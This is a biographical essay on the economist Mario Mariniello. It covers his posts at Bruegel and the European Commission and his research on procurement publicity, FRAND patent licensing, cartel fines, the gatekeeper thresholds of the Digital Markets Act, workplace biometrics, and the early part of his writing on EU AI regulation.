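# Mario Mariniello: from competition economist to writer on AI regulation

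## His training and the posts he has held

Mario Mariniello is an economist and a senior fellow at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels, where he works on artificial intelligence, digital markets and competition policy. Readers of AI policy mostly know him from papers published in 2025 and 2026 about how the European Union should regulate AI and who should enforce the rules.

He trained in Italy and since 2007 has moved back and forth between Bruegel and the European Commission, the EU's executive. He has worked in three parts of the Commission. At DG Competition, which enforces EU rules on cartels, abuse of market power, mergers and state aid, he belonged to the Chief Economist Team, which supplies the economic analysis in the department's cases. He also worked at the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), the in-house think tank that gave analysis and policy advice to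 Jean-Claude Juncker, Commission President from 2014 to 2019, and the other commissioners. At DG Employment, which deals with jobs and social policy, he worked on the use of AI in workplaces. Bruegel is outside the Commission, and its fellows publish research and recommendations under their own names.

Bruegel's current biography, *Mario Mariniello*, gives years for his four degrees but none for his Commission posts. He worked in the Chief Economist Team from 2007 to 2012, according to an older version of that biography, and joined Bruegel in October 2012, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mario Mariniello*. The dates of his later jobs have to be pieced together, and some remain unknown.

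| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | BA in political science | Florence |
| 2003 | MSc in economics | CORIPE, Turin |
| 2007 to 2012 | Member of the Chief Economist Team | DG Competition |
| February 2008 | PhD in industrial organisation | European University Institute, Florence |
| October 2012 to an unknown date | Fellow in competition policy and regulation | Bruegel |
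| Unknown date to March 2020 | Digital adviser | EPSC |
| 2020 (month unknown) to about mid-2022 at the latest | Senior fellow | Bruegel |
| Start and end unknown; in post in 2022 or later | Work on AI in workplaces | DG Employment |
| From September 2024 | Non-resident fellow | Bruegel |
| 2025 | BA in philosophy | KU Leuven |
| From some point between March and September 2026 | Senior fellow | Bruegel |

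### The undated years

Mariniello's post at the EPSC ended in March 2020, a few months after Juncker left office, according to his signed statement for Bruegel, *Annual Disclosure of Outside Interests* (Mariniello, 2020). The start date is uncertain. The last papers from his first Bruegel period in the catalogue European Sources Online's *Mariniello, Mario* date from July 2015, but this is only a rough marker because a paper can come out after its author has changed jobs. The author register EconPapers' *Details about Mario Mariniello*, last updated in February 2017, lists Bruegel as his workplace, so either he was still there or nobody had corrected the entry.

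He was back at Bruegel by 18 December 2020, when he signed that disclosure. He signed the next one, *Annual Disclosure of Outside Interests* (2021), on 17 March 2021. His textbook, *Digital Economic Policy* (2022), came out in July 2022, and its author note lists the senior fellowship as a past position.

DG Employment is the worst documented of his jobs. The only evidence of when he worked there is an undated interview on the business news site BRINK, *How Well Is the EU Regulating the Digital Space?*, which introduces him as the author of the 2022 textbook and a current member of the Commission's unit on the future of work. BRINK does not name the department, but the description fits DG Employment, so he was probably there in 2022 or soon after. It is unclear when he left. The author note to his article on fines for large digital platforms dates his non-resident fellowship from September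 2024, but a non-resident fellow publishes with a think tank without being on its resident staff, and may well have another employer.

Published biographies of Mariniello also disagree about his position at Bruegel. Bruegel's archived list of *Former scholars* describes him as someone who "was Senior Fellow", which is true of the period that began in 2020 but is now out of date. The College of Europe is a postgraduate institute where he is a visiting professor, and an older version of its page *Mario MARINIELLO* lists him as a non-resident fellow. That version includes his philosophy degree, so it dates from 2025 or later. His Bruegel policy brief of 5 March 2026, on an EU digital enforcement authority, still gave the non-resident title. By September 2026 the College of Europe had changed its page to "Senior Fellow", matching Bruegel's current biography. He was therefore promoted between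 those two dates, though the exact month is undocumented.

### Industrial organisation, and rules before and after the fact

His doctorate was in industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete when a market falls short of the textbook ideal of many small sellers. It covers why some markets end up with two or three large firms, what keeps newcomers out, and how this affects prices, quality and innovation. A competition economist studies these questions in actual cases, and lawyers use the findings in their arguments. If two airlines want to merge, for example, the economist works out which routes both of them fly, whether a third airline could easily enter those routes, and how far fares would rise if none did.

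Much of Mariniello's later writing depends on a distinction between ex-ante and ex-post rules. Ex-ante rules set duties before a product goes on sale or any harm occurs, while ex-post rules act afterwards, through monitoring, courts, fines or liability. Road safety uses both: the driving test is an ex-ante rule, while speeding fines and claims for damages after a crash are ex-post. The test burdens every driver, including the many who would never have hurt anyone, and it only screens for dangers that its designers thought of. Fines and damages fall on those who did something wrong, but they come late, depend on somebody noticing, and cannot undo a death.

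Competition law also uses both ex-ante and ex-post control. DG Competition examines large mergers before the companies may complete them and pursues cartels after the fact, so an economist in the Chief Economist Team sees both methods in use. Mariniello's June 2026 policy brief on AI regulation also combines the two, according to Bruegel's one-line summary, which describes a lower ex-ante burden in exchange for stronger ex-post monitoring, judicial review and liability.

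### The thesis and the study of public tenders

Mariniello defended his thesis, *Competition and the Role of Public Authorities*, at the European University Institute on 8 February 2008. Massimo Motta supervised it and examined it with Bruce Lyons, Paul Seabright and Karl Schlag. Two of the three chapters are theoretical and deal with how state subsidies affect competition and development. EconPapers lists a 2006 working paper of his on the same theme, with a journal version in 2013. It is about whether the EU should ban governments from luring foreign companies with aid for variable costs, which rise with output, such as materials.

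The third chapter is mainly empirical and concerns public tenders, in which an authority invites firms to compete for a contract. Mariniello and the economist Decio Coviello used Italian data to study whether advertising a tender more widely produces more competition. They published a first version, *Does Publicity Affect Competition?* (Coviello and Mariniello, 2008), a month before the defence. A footnote in that paper already describes Mariniello as a member of the Chief Economist Team.

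The answer looks obvious, since a firm cannot bid for a contract it has never heard of. But preparing a bid costs money, and a firm that sees a tender in a national newspaper can guess that many others have seen it too and decide not to bother. Coviello and Mariniello set this out in a model. Suppose $n$ firms know of the tender, each would gain some value $v$ from the contract, and bidding costs $c$. The firm that is just indifferent between bidding and staying away has a value that satisfies

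$$v\,F(v)^{n-1} = c$$

where $F(v)$ is the chance that any one rival values the contract less than $v$. The left-hand side is the value of winning multiplied by the chance that no stronger rival is about. When $n$ goes up, that chance shrinks, so $v$ has to be higher before a bid is worth making, and weaker firms drop out. The firms that remain bid harder. Which effect wins depends on the numbers, and Coviello and Mariniello construct an example with 20 potential bidders in which the authority does best by leaving firms with some searching to do, even if advertising is free.

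Answering the question therefore required data, but simply comparing advertised and unadvertised tenders would mislead. An official in league with local firms may keep a tender quiet, and that official's auctions will differ in other ways too. Italian law made it possible to avoid this problem, because until July 2006 the publicity required for public works depended on the starting value of the contract. Below 500,000 euros, a notice on the authority's own board was enough. From 500,000 to one million, the authority also had to use the regional official journal and at least two provincial newspapers. Above one million, it had to use national newspapers and the national official journal, and above roughly 6.5 million, the official journal of the European Community.

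A regression discontinuity design uses thresholds like these. A road repair worth 490,000 euros and one worth 510,000 are much the same job, but the law requires wider publicity for the second. If the number of bidders jumps at the threshold, publicity is the likely cause. Many authorities ignored the rule (only 71 percent complied in the regional band), so Coviello and Mariniello divided the jump in bidders by the actual jump in publicity. They also checked whether officials were lowering contract values to stay under a threshold, and found no sign of it at the first one.

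The data covered 41,510 auctions from 2000 to 2005, each for works worth at least 150,000 euros. Firms bid a rebate, a percentage off the starting price. The average auction had 38 bidders and a winning rebate of 16 percent. Moving from local to regional publicity brought about 19 more bidders and raised the winning rebate by 4.9 percentage points. On a contract of 516,000 euros, that saves the authority about 25,000 euros, while the advertising costs about 1,000 euros.

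Moving from regional to national publicity did not significantly increase the number of bidders or the rebate, although a notice in the national journal could cost 7,000 to 8,000 euros. This weakened the case for a new law that, from July 2006, required national publication for all works tenders above 150,000 euros. Moving to European publicity barely changed the number of bidders but raised the rebate by 10 points. Coviello and Mariniello suspected that it attracted more efficient firms, but they had not yet tested this.

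These estimates are less solid than the headline numbers make them look. Crossing the first threshold raised actual publicity by only a fifth of a level, so the estimated effect of 19 bidders comes from dividing a jump of around four by one fifth. Coviello and Mariniello report that the jumps before this division are not statistically different from zero. When they kept only auctions close to the 500,000-euro line, roughly half the sample, the rebate effect was 6.2 points with a standard error of 4.4, too imprecise to rule out no effect. The result is supported by the fact that the estimate stayed between 4 and 6.7 points in every variant they tried.

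The study went through two more versions. In *The Role of Publicity Requirements on Entry and Auctions Outcomes* (2010), Coviello and Mariniello added that regional publicity made the winner more likely to come from outside the region and less likely to be a small company. The final version, *Publicity requirements in public procurement*, appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2014. It centres on the regional requirement and confirms that publicity brings more bidders and higher rebates. It also examines whether firms that win with low bids do worse work. Coviello and Mariniello found no adverse effect on the share of works that firms delivered late or passed to subcontractors.

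A later American study had a different result on that last point. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2021), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, examined about 86,000 contracts of the US Department of Defense, which must advertise contracts online if it expects them to exceed 25,000 dollars. Advertising raised the number of bids by roughly 60 percent and cut prices by 6 percent, much as in Italy. But cost overruns became 7 percent more likely and delays 8 percent more likely, mostly in services and complex purchases, where the extra costs outweighed the lower price. Publicity saved money overall only for simple goods.

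One possible reason for the difference is that Italian law admitted only firms that an outside body had certified for works of that type and size, which kept the least qualified bidders out of the auction. Carril and colleagues found that the American problems came from such bidders, who entered only because of the advertisement and then overran their budgets more often than the suppliers officials would have invited.

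## Competition economist at the Commission and at Bruegel

### The economists' part in a case

Bruegel credits Mariniello with developing the economic analysis of antitrust and merger cases in technology and transport during his years in the Chief Economist Team, but does not name the cases.

The work itself is easier to document. *Economics at DG Competition, 2009–2010* (Neven and de la Mano, 2010) is an inside account of one year, when Damien Neven was the Commission's chief competition economist. One case concerned British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia, which wanted to share revenue on flights between Europe and North America. DG Competition had to know whether business and economy tickets compete, so it surveyed passengers at Heathrow. Among business travellers, 30 to 40 percent said they would change airline if their fare went up, while only 4 to 15 percent said they would move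 to a cheaper cabin. This supported treating business class as a separate market.

The economists then compared fares across routes and over time, allowing for flight frequency, aircraft size, population and other factors. With one fewer competitor, restricted economy fares were 5.5 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 9.4) and flexible business fares were 2.2 percent higher. The airlines offered to release take-off and landing slots at Heathrow to a competitor, and the Commission accepted the offer in July 2010.

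The Intel case concerned rebates that the chipmaker gave computer makers for buying all or nearly all their processors from it. The question was whether a rival with the same costs could have matched them. Suppose a computer maker buys 100 chips from Intel at 100 euros each and gets 10 euros back on each chip if it stays loyal, so it pays 9,000 euros. A newcomer can realistically supply only 20 of the chips. If the computer maker buys those 20 from the newcomer, it loses the rebate and pays Intel 8,000 euros for the other 80. The newcomer can therefore charge at most 1,000 euros for its 20 chips, or 50 euros each. If a chip costs 60 euros to make, the newcomer stays out, even if it is as efficient as Intel. The Commission found that Intel's real rebates had this effect and fined it 1.06 billion euros in 2009. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022, partly because it found errors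 in the Commission's test.

Neven and de la Mano thank Mariniello and nine other people for help with the article or for work on its cases, without saying who did what. The one clue to his role is that their discussion of Qualcomm, a company accused of overcharging for mobile phone patents, defines fair licensing terms in almost the same words as an article he published a year later. He may have worked on that case or drafted the passage, but he may equally have adopted wording the whole team used.

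### Patents in technical standards

That article was about his main theme of these years, patents in technical standards. Phones from different makers can connect to the same network because they all follow one standard. Such standards usually rely on patented inventions, and choosing a standard changes what the owners of those patents can charge.

Suppose two patented inventions could do the same job in a new phone standard. Patent A makes each device worth 1 euro more than patent B would, and the owner of B would license it for almost nothing. Before the industry decides, the owner of A can charge at most 1 euro per device, because manufacturers would choose B at any higher price. The industry chooses A, and manufacturers design their chips and factories around it. Switching to B would now cost them 10 euros per device. The owner of A can therefore demand almost 11 euros, although the invention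 is no better than before, a problem economists call hold-up.

Standard-setting organisations try to prevent it by asking patent owners to promise to license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise does not include a price, because nobody yet knows what the patents will be worth. Europe's standards institute adopted the 3G mobile standard at the end of 1999, for example, and the first European networks started more than three years later. The vague wording makes it possible to agree on a standard but leads to lawsuits about what "fair" means.

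Building on a framework by Cecilio Madero and Nicholas Banasevic, Mariniello (2011) proposed a way for competition authorities to decide whether an owner had broken the promise, in *Fair, Reasonable and Non-Discriminatory (FRAND) Terms*. His benchmark is the rate the owner would have accepted while still competing to be chosen, if everyone had known then what they know now. If the phones sell so well that A turns out to be worth 3 euros more than B, the owner may charge 3 euros, but not 13.

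Since that rate is hard to calculate, he added a screening test. An authority should go further only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Before the standard, there was a credible alternative to the chosen technology.
2. Before the standard, manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen what the patent owner would later demand.
3. After the standard, the owner demands worse terms than before.
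4. After the standard, the manufacturer is locked into the technology.

If the owner of A had hinted at 1 euro and now wants 8, all four conditions hold. If patent B had never existed, the owner would pass the screen, because its power would have come from the invention. The owner would also pass if it had announced 8 euros at the start and the industry had chosen A anyway. Failing the screen does not prove a violation. The authority must then estimate what the owner could have charged if the standard had not strengthened its position, according to a summary of the article, *FRAND terms from a competition authority's approach* (2011).

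Four months after he joined Bruegel, Mariniello (2013) went further in *European Antitrust Control and Standard Setting*, arguing that an authority should not need a FRAND promise to act. It should ask whether the standard gave one side bargaining power it had not earned through a better product. Some patent owners make no promise because they take no part in setting the standard, while others buy their patents from a company that made one. In 2008 Nokia complained to the Commission about IPCom, which had bought patents from Bosch and, according to Nokia, ignored Bosch's promise. IPCom agreed to honour the promise in 2009, and the Commission closed the matter without setting a precedent.

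His approach also avoids a legal difficulty illustrated by the Rambus case. The Commission suspected Rambus, a designer of memory chips, of hiding its patents while an industry body was writing a standard, then claiming royalties once chipmakers could no longer switch. But the EU's ban on abuse of market power applies only to companies that are already dominant, and Rambus became dominant only after the alleged deceit. In Neven and de la Mano's account, the authority has to show that the concealment was intentional. For Mariniello, the concealment was only evidence that the standard had given Rambus market power that its technology did not justify, and the abuse was charging for that power. The case ended in a settlement that capped Rambus's royalties for five years.

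The same reasoning can protect patent owners. Suppose the fair royalty is 4 percent. An owner who uses the standard to get 6 percent is practising hold-up. But a large manufacturer could threaten to sue a small inventor for breaking its FRAND promise and push the royalty down to 2 percent. This "reverse hold-up" discourages future inventions. The manufacturer has made no promise, so an authority that only enforces promises cannot help. Mariniello pointed out that a US patent lawsuit in 2011 could cost between $650,000 and $5 million, and the average trial took two and a half years.

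His evidence for reverse hold-up is thin. He acknowledged that no case had become public, but argued that a lack of disputes does not prove a lack of harm. The studies he cited show that small firms struggle with patent litigation in general, but not that manufacturers use standards to underpay them.

A broader objection is that competition authorities should not police prices at all. A high price tends to attract competitors, who bring it down, and it may be the reward for risky research. Authorities are also poorly equipped to judge what a fair price is, and politicians will be tempted to interfere. Mariniello accepted most of this for ordinary markets, but argued that a standard is different because the industry has deliberately ended competition between technologies. The extra 10 euros in the example do not reward research, so taking them away does not punish it. The authority can compare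 companies' internal documents from before and after the standard to see whether the balance of power has shifted, without having to find the ideal price.

This answers the worry about innovation better than the worry about measurement. Internal documents may show that the owner of A became stronger, but the authority still needs some idea of the original 1 euro to call 8 euros unfair. Later court rulings make this a little easier. *Sanctioning unfair royalty rate by the SEP holder* reports that the highest civil courts in Britain and Germany have accepted that a range of royalties can be FRAND. An authority could therefore concentrate on demands far outside any plausible range.

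### Do fines deter cartels?

In the spring of the same year he turned to companies that secretly agree on prices. In *Do European Union fines deter price-fixing?* (Bruegel, 2013), Mariniello argued that there was no case for lowering EU cartel fines. Industry representatives had complained that the fines were too high, especially since the Commission changed its guidelines in 2006, and many argued for leniency during the economic crisis. Mariniello used the Commission's decisions from 2001 to 2012, which covered 73 cartels and 479 companies and imposed 18.4 billion euros in fines.

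In theory, a fine should reflect the chance of getting caught. If a company expects to gain 1 million euros from a cartel and has a 15 percent chance of being caught, the fine must be at least about 6.7 million euros to deter it. Mariniello's own test, which he summarised in VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing*, was much easier to pass. It required only that the fine be at least as large as the gain, enough to deter a company certain of being caught.

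Nobody can observe that gain directly, so he estimated it. In his cautious scenario, the cartel raises prices by 15 percent, companies had a 15 percent profit margin beforehand, and customers buy 2 percent less for every 1 percent increase in price. If the original price is 1, the cost is 0.85, the new price is 1.15 and sales fall by 30 percent. The extra profit as a share of the cartel's sales is then

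$$\frac{(1.15-0.85)\times 0.70-0.15}{1.15\times 0.70}\approx 0.0745$$

or about 7.4 percent in his figures. In a second scenario, prices rise by 30 percent and customers react half as strongly, which gives 18.1 percent.

He also discounted profits and fines by 5 percent a year, back to the start of the cartel. By his estimate, a company is punished 10 to 20 years after it decides to break the law, when the managers responsible may have retired. At 5 percent a year, a fine 15 years away counts for less than half its face value.

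He had the necessary sales figures for 63 cases. In the cautious scenario, the fine was smaller than the extra profit in 27 of them, or 43 percent. In the second scenario, the share was 81 percent. But he saw problems with simply raising fines. Higher fines might scare companies away from legitimate joint projects, they run into legal ceilings, and courts may reduce them. He preferred personal penalties for the company officers responsible, along with faster investigations. Halving the length of investigations would raise the average fine, valued at the start of the cartel, from 20.3 to 22.5 million euros.

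The study soon reached the European Parliament. According to Agence Europe's *Fines not enough of a deterrent* (2013), the Belgian member Marc Tarabella wrote to the competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, in September 2013 to demand an explanation for fines that were too low in 80 percent of cases. The 80 percent figure matches only the second scenario.

The gap between 43 and 81 percent shows how much the result depends on the assumed price increase. Mariniello also warned that the 63 cases might not be typical. In 2015 Allain, Boyer and colleagues judged the Commission's policy more favourably, concluding in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* that most of its recent fines were high enough to deter cartels. In their model, a cartel survives only if its members resist the temptation to undercut one another, and the prospect of a fine affects that temptation. A fine can therefore break up a cartel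 without wiping out all its profit.

### Political pressure and the design of authorities

Among his other Bruegel papers, EconPapers lists one from 2014 that ranks manufacturing sectors by antitrust risk, and European Sources Online lists two from 2015: one with Francesco Salemi on the fragmentation of EU mobile telecoms markets, and one with André Sapir on the development of the single market. *Antitrust, Regulatory Capture and Economic Integration* (Mariniello, Neven and Padilla, 2015) is about regulatory capture, in which an authority ends up serving particular interests. It draws on two of Mariniello's earlier studies. In one, he found that every merger on which China imposed conditions up to October 2013 involved a foreign company. In the other, he looked at 22 large cross-border deals in Europe in which governments intervened because of the buyer's nationality. Economic worries other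 than consumers' interests, such as job losses, played a significant part in 14.

Mariniello and colleagues suspected political pressure at the Commission too. When Telefónica bought its German rival E-Plus, the Commission required it to open up less than half of the network capacity that E-Plus had used to compete. They also suggested that a letter from 59 US senators may have influenced the approval of Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems in January 2010, when Neven was chief economist, but they gave no evidence that it did.

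They wrote the paper for an expert group on competition and trade convened by the World Economic Forum and a Geneva trade institute. Mariniello also wrote *Competition Agency Design in Globalized Markets* for the group, with William Kovacic, a former chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission. The group's final report, *Competition Policy and Trade in the Global Economy* (Pérez Motta, 2016), lists it as a 2015 paper.

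Designing a competition authority means balancing independence against accountability. If ministers can dismiss its head without much public justification, they can influence its decisions. But if officials answer to nobody, they can favour a company or their own careers with little risk. Mariniello and colleagues thought that detailed published decisions would help, because they let outsiders check the reasoning without giving a minister control. They thought the problem was harder where the same civil service both investigates a case and decides it in the first instance, as the Commission does. They cited some evidence that authorities without independence perform poorly, but cautioned that both independence and performance are hard to measure.

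## Digital adviser, researcher on work, and teacher

### The Commission's in-house think tank

At the EPSC, Mariniello moved from competition cases to digital policy in general. According to Bruegel, he led its work on the digital single market as digital adviser. This was the Juncker Commission's plan to make selling, streaming and sending data across the EU's internal borders as easy as doing so within one country. Its targets included shops that refused online orders from other EU countries and national laws that made companies store their data locally.

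The EPSC published Strategic Notes, analytical papers on topics the president chose, with a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own. Its *Enter the Data Economy* (2017) is about why European companies made so little use of data and what the EU could do about it. Data become valuable only when someone collects, stores and analyses them, and a company that dominates one of those steps can hold back everyone who depends on it. Dominance also tends to grow. For example, a search engine with more users gets more feedback, which improves its results and attracts more users. The EPSC wanted data to move freely between countries and between competing services, with clear rules on liability. It also warned that employers could use data analysis to predict which job applicants were likely to become pregnant.

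Mariniello may have had no part in this note. Its opening pages list no author, and he may still have been at Bruegel when it came out. A second note, on AI, followed in March 2018, when Delft Design for Values' *The Age of AI; Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric Machines* (2018) announced it. The note's opening, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ranges from AI's promise against disease and climate change to the danger of totalitarianism and war. Mariniello may well have worked on this second note, but no known record credits him. Juncker also commissioned a study of how AI would change jobs, which Michel Servoz wrote, according to SwissCore's *EPSC study*.

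### The future-of-work project

Back at Bruegel, Mariniello launched and led Future of Work and Inclusive Growth, a research project on technology and jobs. Bruegel (2020) scheduled the launch for its annual meetings on 2 September 2020, so he had probably returned by then. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, the card company's philanthropic arm, supported the project for three years. According to Bruegel's *Future of work and inclusive growth*, the two organisations had worked together on earlier studies, and Bruegel's director, Guntram Wolff, had been a fellow of a Mastercard economic panel since 2013.

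The project studied how technology changes the tasks people do, their relationship with their employer, the skills they need, and inequality outside work. Bruegel's researchers and a network of academics, employers and trade unionists produced papers, podcasts and events. Bruegel (2022) also lists a dashboard for tracking technology's effects on European labour markets. Mariniello co-wrote a paper on hybrid working, wrote opinion pieces on remote work and the rights of gig workers, and took part in a podcast called "Make AI boring again". The project page lists another Bruegel researcher, Laura Nurski, as project leader, so she must have taken over from him.

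*We need more bias in artificial intelligence* (2021), an opinion piece for Bruegel, is an early statement of Mariniello's views on AI. In it he pointed out that an algorithm can discriminate even if its designers do nothing wrong. Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that learned to mark down applications containing the word "woman" because its training data, ten years of applications, came mostly from men. Mariniello welcomed efforts to remove such biases, but thought governments might sometimes need to ban a system or require a bias in the other direction. Men are overrepresented in clinical trials on heart disease, for example, so an algorithm that recruits patients could favour women.

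In his second example, an algorithm that ranks comments in an online chat has to give less weight to discriminatory ones. This is harder to defend than correcting the imbalance in the heart trials, which can be measured, because somebody has to decide which comments are discriminatory. Mariniello accepted that such choices are political. He wanted governments to set a general direction without managing the technology in detail, but he did not explain who should decide in cases like this one.

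### Biometric technologies at work

His most detailed work on AI from these years is *Biometric technologies at work* (2021), a paper with Mia Hoffmann, then a research assistant at Bruegel. The paper examines how AI affects the jobs people still do, whereas research on technology and work had mostly focused on how many jobs machines would replace.

Hoffmann and Mariniello defined biometric technology as AI that uses data about someone's body or behaviour to infer something about that person. The data could be a fingerprint, a heart rate or a typing rhythm, and the inference could concern mood, concentration, health or personality. This definition is broader than the usual meaning of biometrics, which is recognising a person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's face. It includes a device that detects tiredness from eye movements, even if nobody uses it to identify the person.

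They then sorted these technologies by what employers use them for:

| Use | Example | Possible benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A door that opens by fingerprint | No keycard to lose | Nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint |
| Recruitment | Software that scores a candidate's face and voice | Less human prejudice | The score may depend on the lighting |
| Monitoring | A badge that tracks movement and conversation | More consistent recognition of good work | Constant surveillance |
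| Safety and wellbeing | A helmet that detects whether it is being worn | Fewer injuries | The employer may use safety data to judge performance |

Hoffmann and Mariniello acknowledged that the categories overlap. An employer that installs fingerprint readers for security can also use them to check when people arrive and leave.

The same software can both help and harm call-centre workers. The American company Cogito sells software that listens to calls and looks for more than 200 signs of emotion in both speakers' voices. If a customer calling about a wrong bill sounds frustrated, the software prompts the agent to speak more slowly or show more empathy, which may help the call go better. It also alerts a supervisor, who can listen in, so the agent works all day under observation.

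If the software were perfectly accurate and read every accent equally well, it would judge agents more fairly, but they would be watched just as much and perhaps be just as stressed. Hoffmann and Mariniello concluded that removing bias is necessary but does not by itself protect workers. Perfect accuracy is also a generous assumption. They cited a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists, which found that how people show emotion in their faces depends heavily on context. Software that claims to read feelings from faces may therefore not be measuring feelings.

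Hoffmann and Mariniello thought the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed seven months earlier, relied too much on the companies that supply AI to carry the legal duties. A supplier such as Cogito cannot foresee how every call-centre manager will use its alerts. Hoffmann and Mariniello therefore wanted large employers to assess a high-risk system before introducing it, preferably with their workers' help, and to survey the workers afterwards. They also wanted public authorities to collect data on AI use directly from employers, and suggested taxes that would favour safety equipment over intensive monitoring. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 is stricter on one point, because it bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, though the ban does not cover customers' emotions.

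There was only poor evidence on how common these systems were. In a Commission survey, 3 percent of firms used software that analyses emotions, but only about 5 percent of the firms approached had replied. Hoffmann and Mariniello also suspected that employers were investing too little in safety. Injury rates in European industry had fallen mostly before 2013 or 2014, while the number of robots grew mostly afterwards. They used robots as a proxy for biometric equipment, for which there were no figures, and accepted that the comparison was inconclusive. Robots are a weak proxy because a factory can buy welding robots without giving its workers safety sensors.

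### Which platforms are gatekeepers?

A month later Mariniello returned to competition policy with a paper on the draft Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA puts special duties on the largest digital platforms, called gatekeepers. For example, they may not promote their own services over those of rivals, and they face limits on how they use data, as Bruegel's *The difficulty of designating gatekeepers under the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) explains. These ex-ante duties apply to every gatekeeper, so it matters a great deal which companies count as one.

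In principle, a gatekeeper is a platform that businesses and consumers find hard to avoid. To qualify under the draft law, a company had to run a "core platform service", such as a search engine, social network or operating system, and meet a threshold for turnover or market value. The service also needed more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

The Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, disagreed about the details. In Bruegel's *Which platforms will be caught by the Digital Markets Act?*, Mariniello and C. Martins applied four versions of the test to 22 companies. One version was the stricter proposal by Andreas Schwab, the Parliament's lead negotiator, which a parliamentary committee had already replaced with a compromise.

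| Version | Minimum annual turnover in Europe | Or minimum market value | Core services needed | Companies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | €6.5 billion | €65 billion | 1 | 15 |
| Council | €6.5 billion in each of three years | €65 billion | 1 | 13 |
| Parliamentary committee | €8 billion | €80 billion | 1 | 12 |
| Schwab | €10 billion | €100 billion | 2 | 7 |

Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft were gatekeepers in every version. No version included Netflix or Spotify, because neither ran a service on the list. Most companies that fell outside Schwab's proposal did so because they offered only one core service, but the media group Vivendi was excluded because of its size. Schwab's version had caused concern in the United States, where critics thought he had designed it to catch only non-EU companies.

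Mariniello and Martins found no economic formula behind the thresholds. They thought the Commission had probably started with a rough idea of which companies it wanted to cover and then chosen numbers to fit. Low thresholds would burden companies that do no harm and overstretch the officials who enforce the law, while high ones would let powerful companies escape it.

A platform's size is also an imperfect guide to its power. A hotel can offer its rooms on several booking sites and on its own website, so it may be able to do without even a very large booking site. Leaving a phone's operating system is harder, because it means buying a new phone. Several experts whose proposals Mariniello and Martins reviewed therefore wanted the test to consider how easily customers can use more than one platform.

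The counts in the table are upper limits for these 22 companies, because Mariniello and Martins could not find enough data to apply the user thresholds. The final law set the thresholds at 7.5 billion euros in turnover or 75 billion in market value, and required only one core service. That is between the Commission's version, which covered up to 15 of the companies, and the committee's, which covered up to 12. But the Commission named only six gatekeepers in September 2023: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. It added Booking, the hotel site's owner, in May 2024. Companies that meet the thresholds can still contest their status, as *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* (Bostoen and Monti, 2025) describes in its study of the first 34 decisions.

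### AI in workplaces at DG Employment

Bruegel gives no details of Mariniello's next job, at DG Employment, and no publication or policy file from his time there carries his name. It is therefore unclear whether he pursued any of the proposals he had made with Hoffmann.

Mariniello's interview with BRINK is the best guide to his thinking at the time, though he stressed that he was speaking for himself. It probably dates from before the end of March 2023, when BRINK moved to another platform. He said governments could no longer leave digital markets alone, because societies were becoming more unequal as they became more digital. He wanted governments to protect people without stifling innovation, and warned against emotional reactions, such as banning online anonymity to fight disinformation. People who spread lies professionally would get around the ban, while others might stop speaking freely.

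Mariniello explained disinformation in economic terms. False news spreads faster than other news and brings platforms more traffic, but the rest of society bears the harm. He thought more competition would help because users could move to a better platform. That works only if users want to leave. If false stories attract them, competing platforms have the same reason to spread those stories. Mariniello also called for better education.

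He said that officials cannot regulate AI well if they do not understand it, and that they should begin by using digital tools themselves. He said they should also try to anticipate problems, but not regulate things that do not exist yet. He recommended that public bodies become less hierarchical and outsource more. Outsourcing may work against his aim of having officials understand AI, because an authority that hands technical work to contractors can end up with less expertise of its own.

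### The textbook and the courses

Mariniello's 464-page textbook *Digital Economic Policy*, published by Oxford University Press in July 2022, brings most of these subjects together. He wrote it to prepare students to give economically sound advice to an EU policymaker. The book presents analytical tools and uses them to assess EU policies, with an appendix on microeconomics for those who need it.

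The bookseller Schweitzer lists the book's 15 chapters, in four parts. The first part introduces the digital economy and the effects of the pandemic. The second covers infrastructure, including telecoms networks, data and cybersecurity, and the third covers online platforms and commerce. The last part is about society, with chapters on employment, inequality, disinformation and, finally, AI. According to the publisher's description, AI is one of several technologies that have shaken the economy, and governments should set rules for new markets before problems become entrenched. Searches turn up no published reviews.

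It developed alongside his teaching. In his disclosure for 2020, Mariniello declared a visiting professorship at the College of Europe. In the next one, he declared paid teaching there and at the University of Namur in Belgium, where he taught digital economic policy. He had also taught European economic integration to master's students at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. He taught at the University of Florence too, but his biographies do not give the subject or dates.

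Only the College of Europe post is current. At its campus in Natolin, Warsaw, he teaches a course called "Digital Economy", which gives students an economist's view of the Commission's digital agenda. AI filled one of the textbook's 15 chapters, but the College of Europe now says the course particularly emphasizes AI, including the structure of AI markets, regulation and governance.

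## How he came to write on AI regulation

### From platforms to the AI Act

After his return to Bruegel in September 2024, Mariniello first went back to competition policy. In 2025 he proposed that gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) should have to prove that their mergers would not harm competition, according to Bruegel's summary. Normally the Commission has to show that a merger would cause harm. He also argued that it would make no sense for the Commission to back down from DMA fines because of American pressure.

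He wrote about AI again that autumn, when the Commission was preparing to lighten the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act. Like a product-safety law, the Act requires more of suppliers whose systems pose greater risks. It bans some uses. It treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or if people use it in areas such as hiring, education or critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have separate duties. National authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models and can fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

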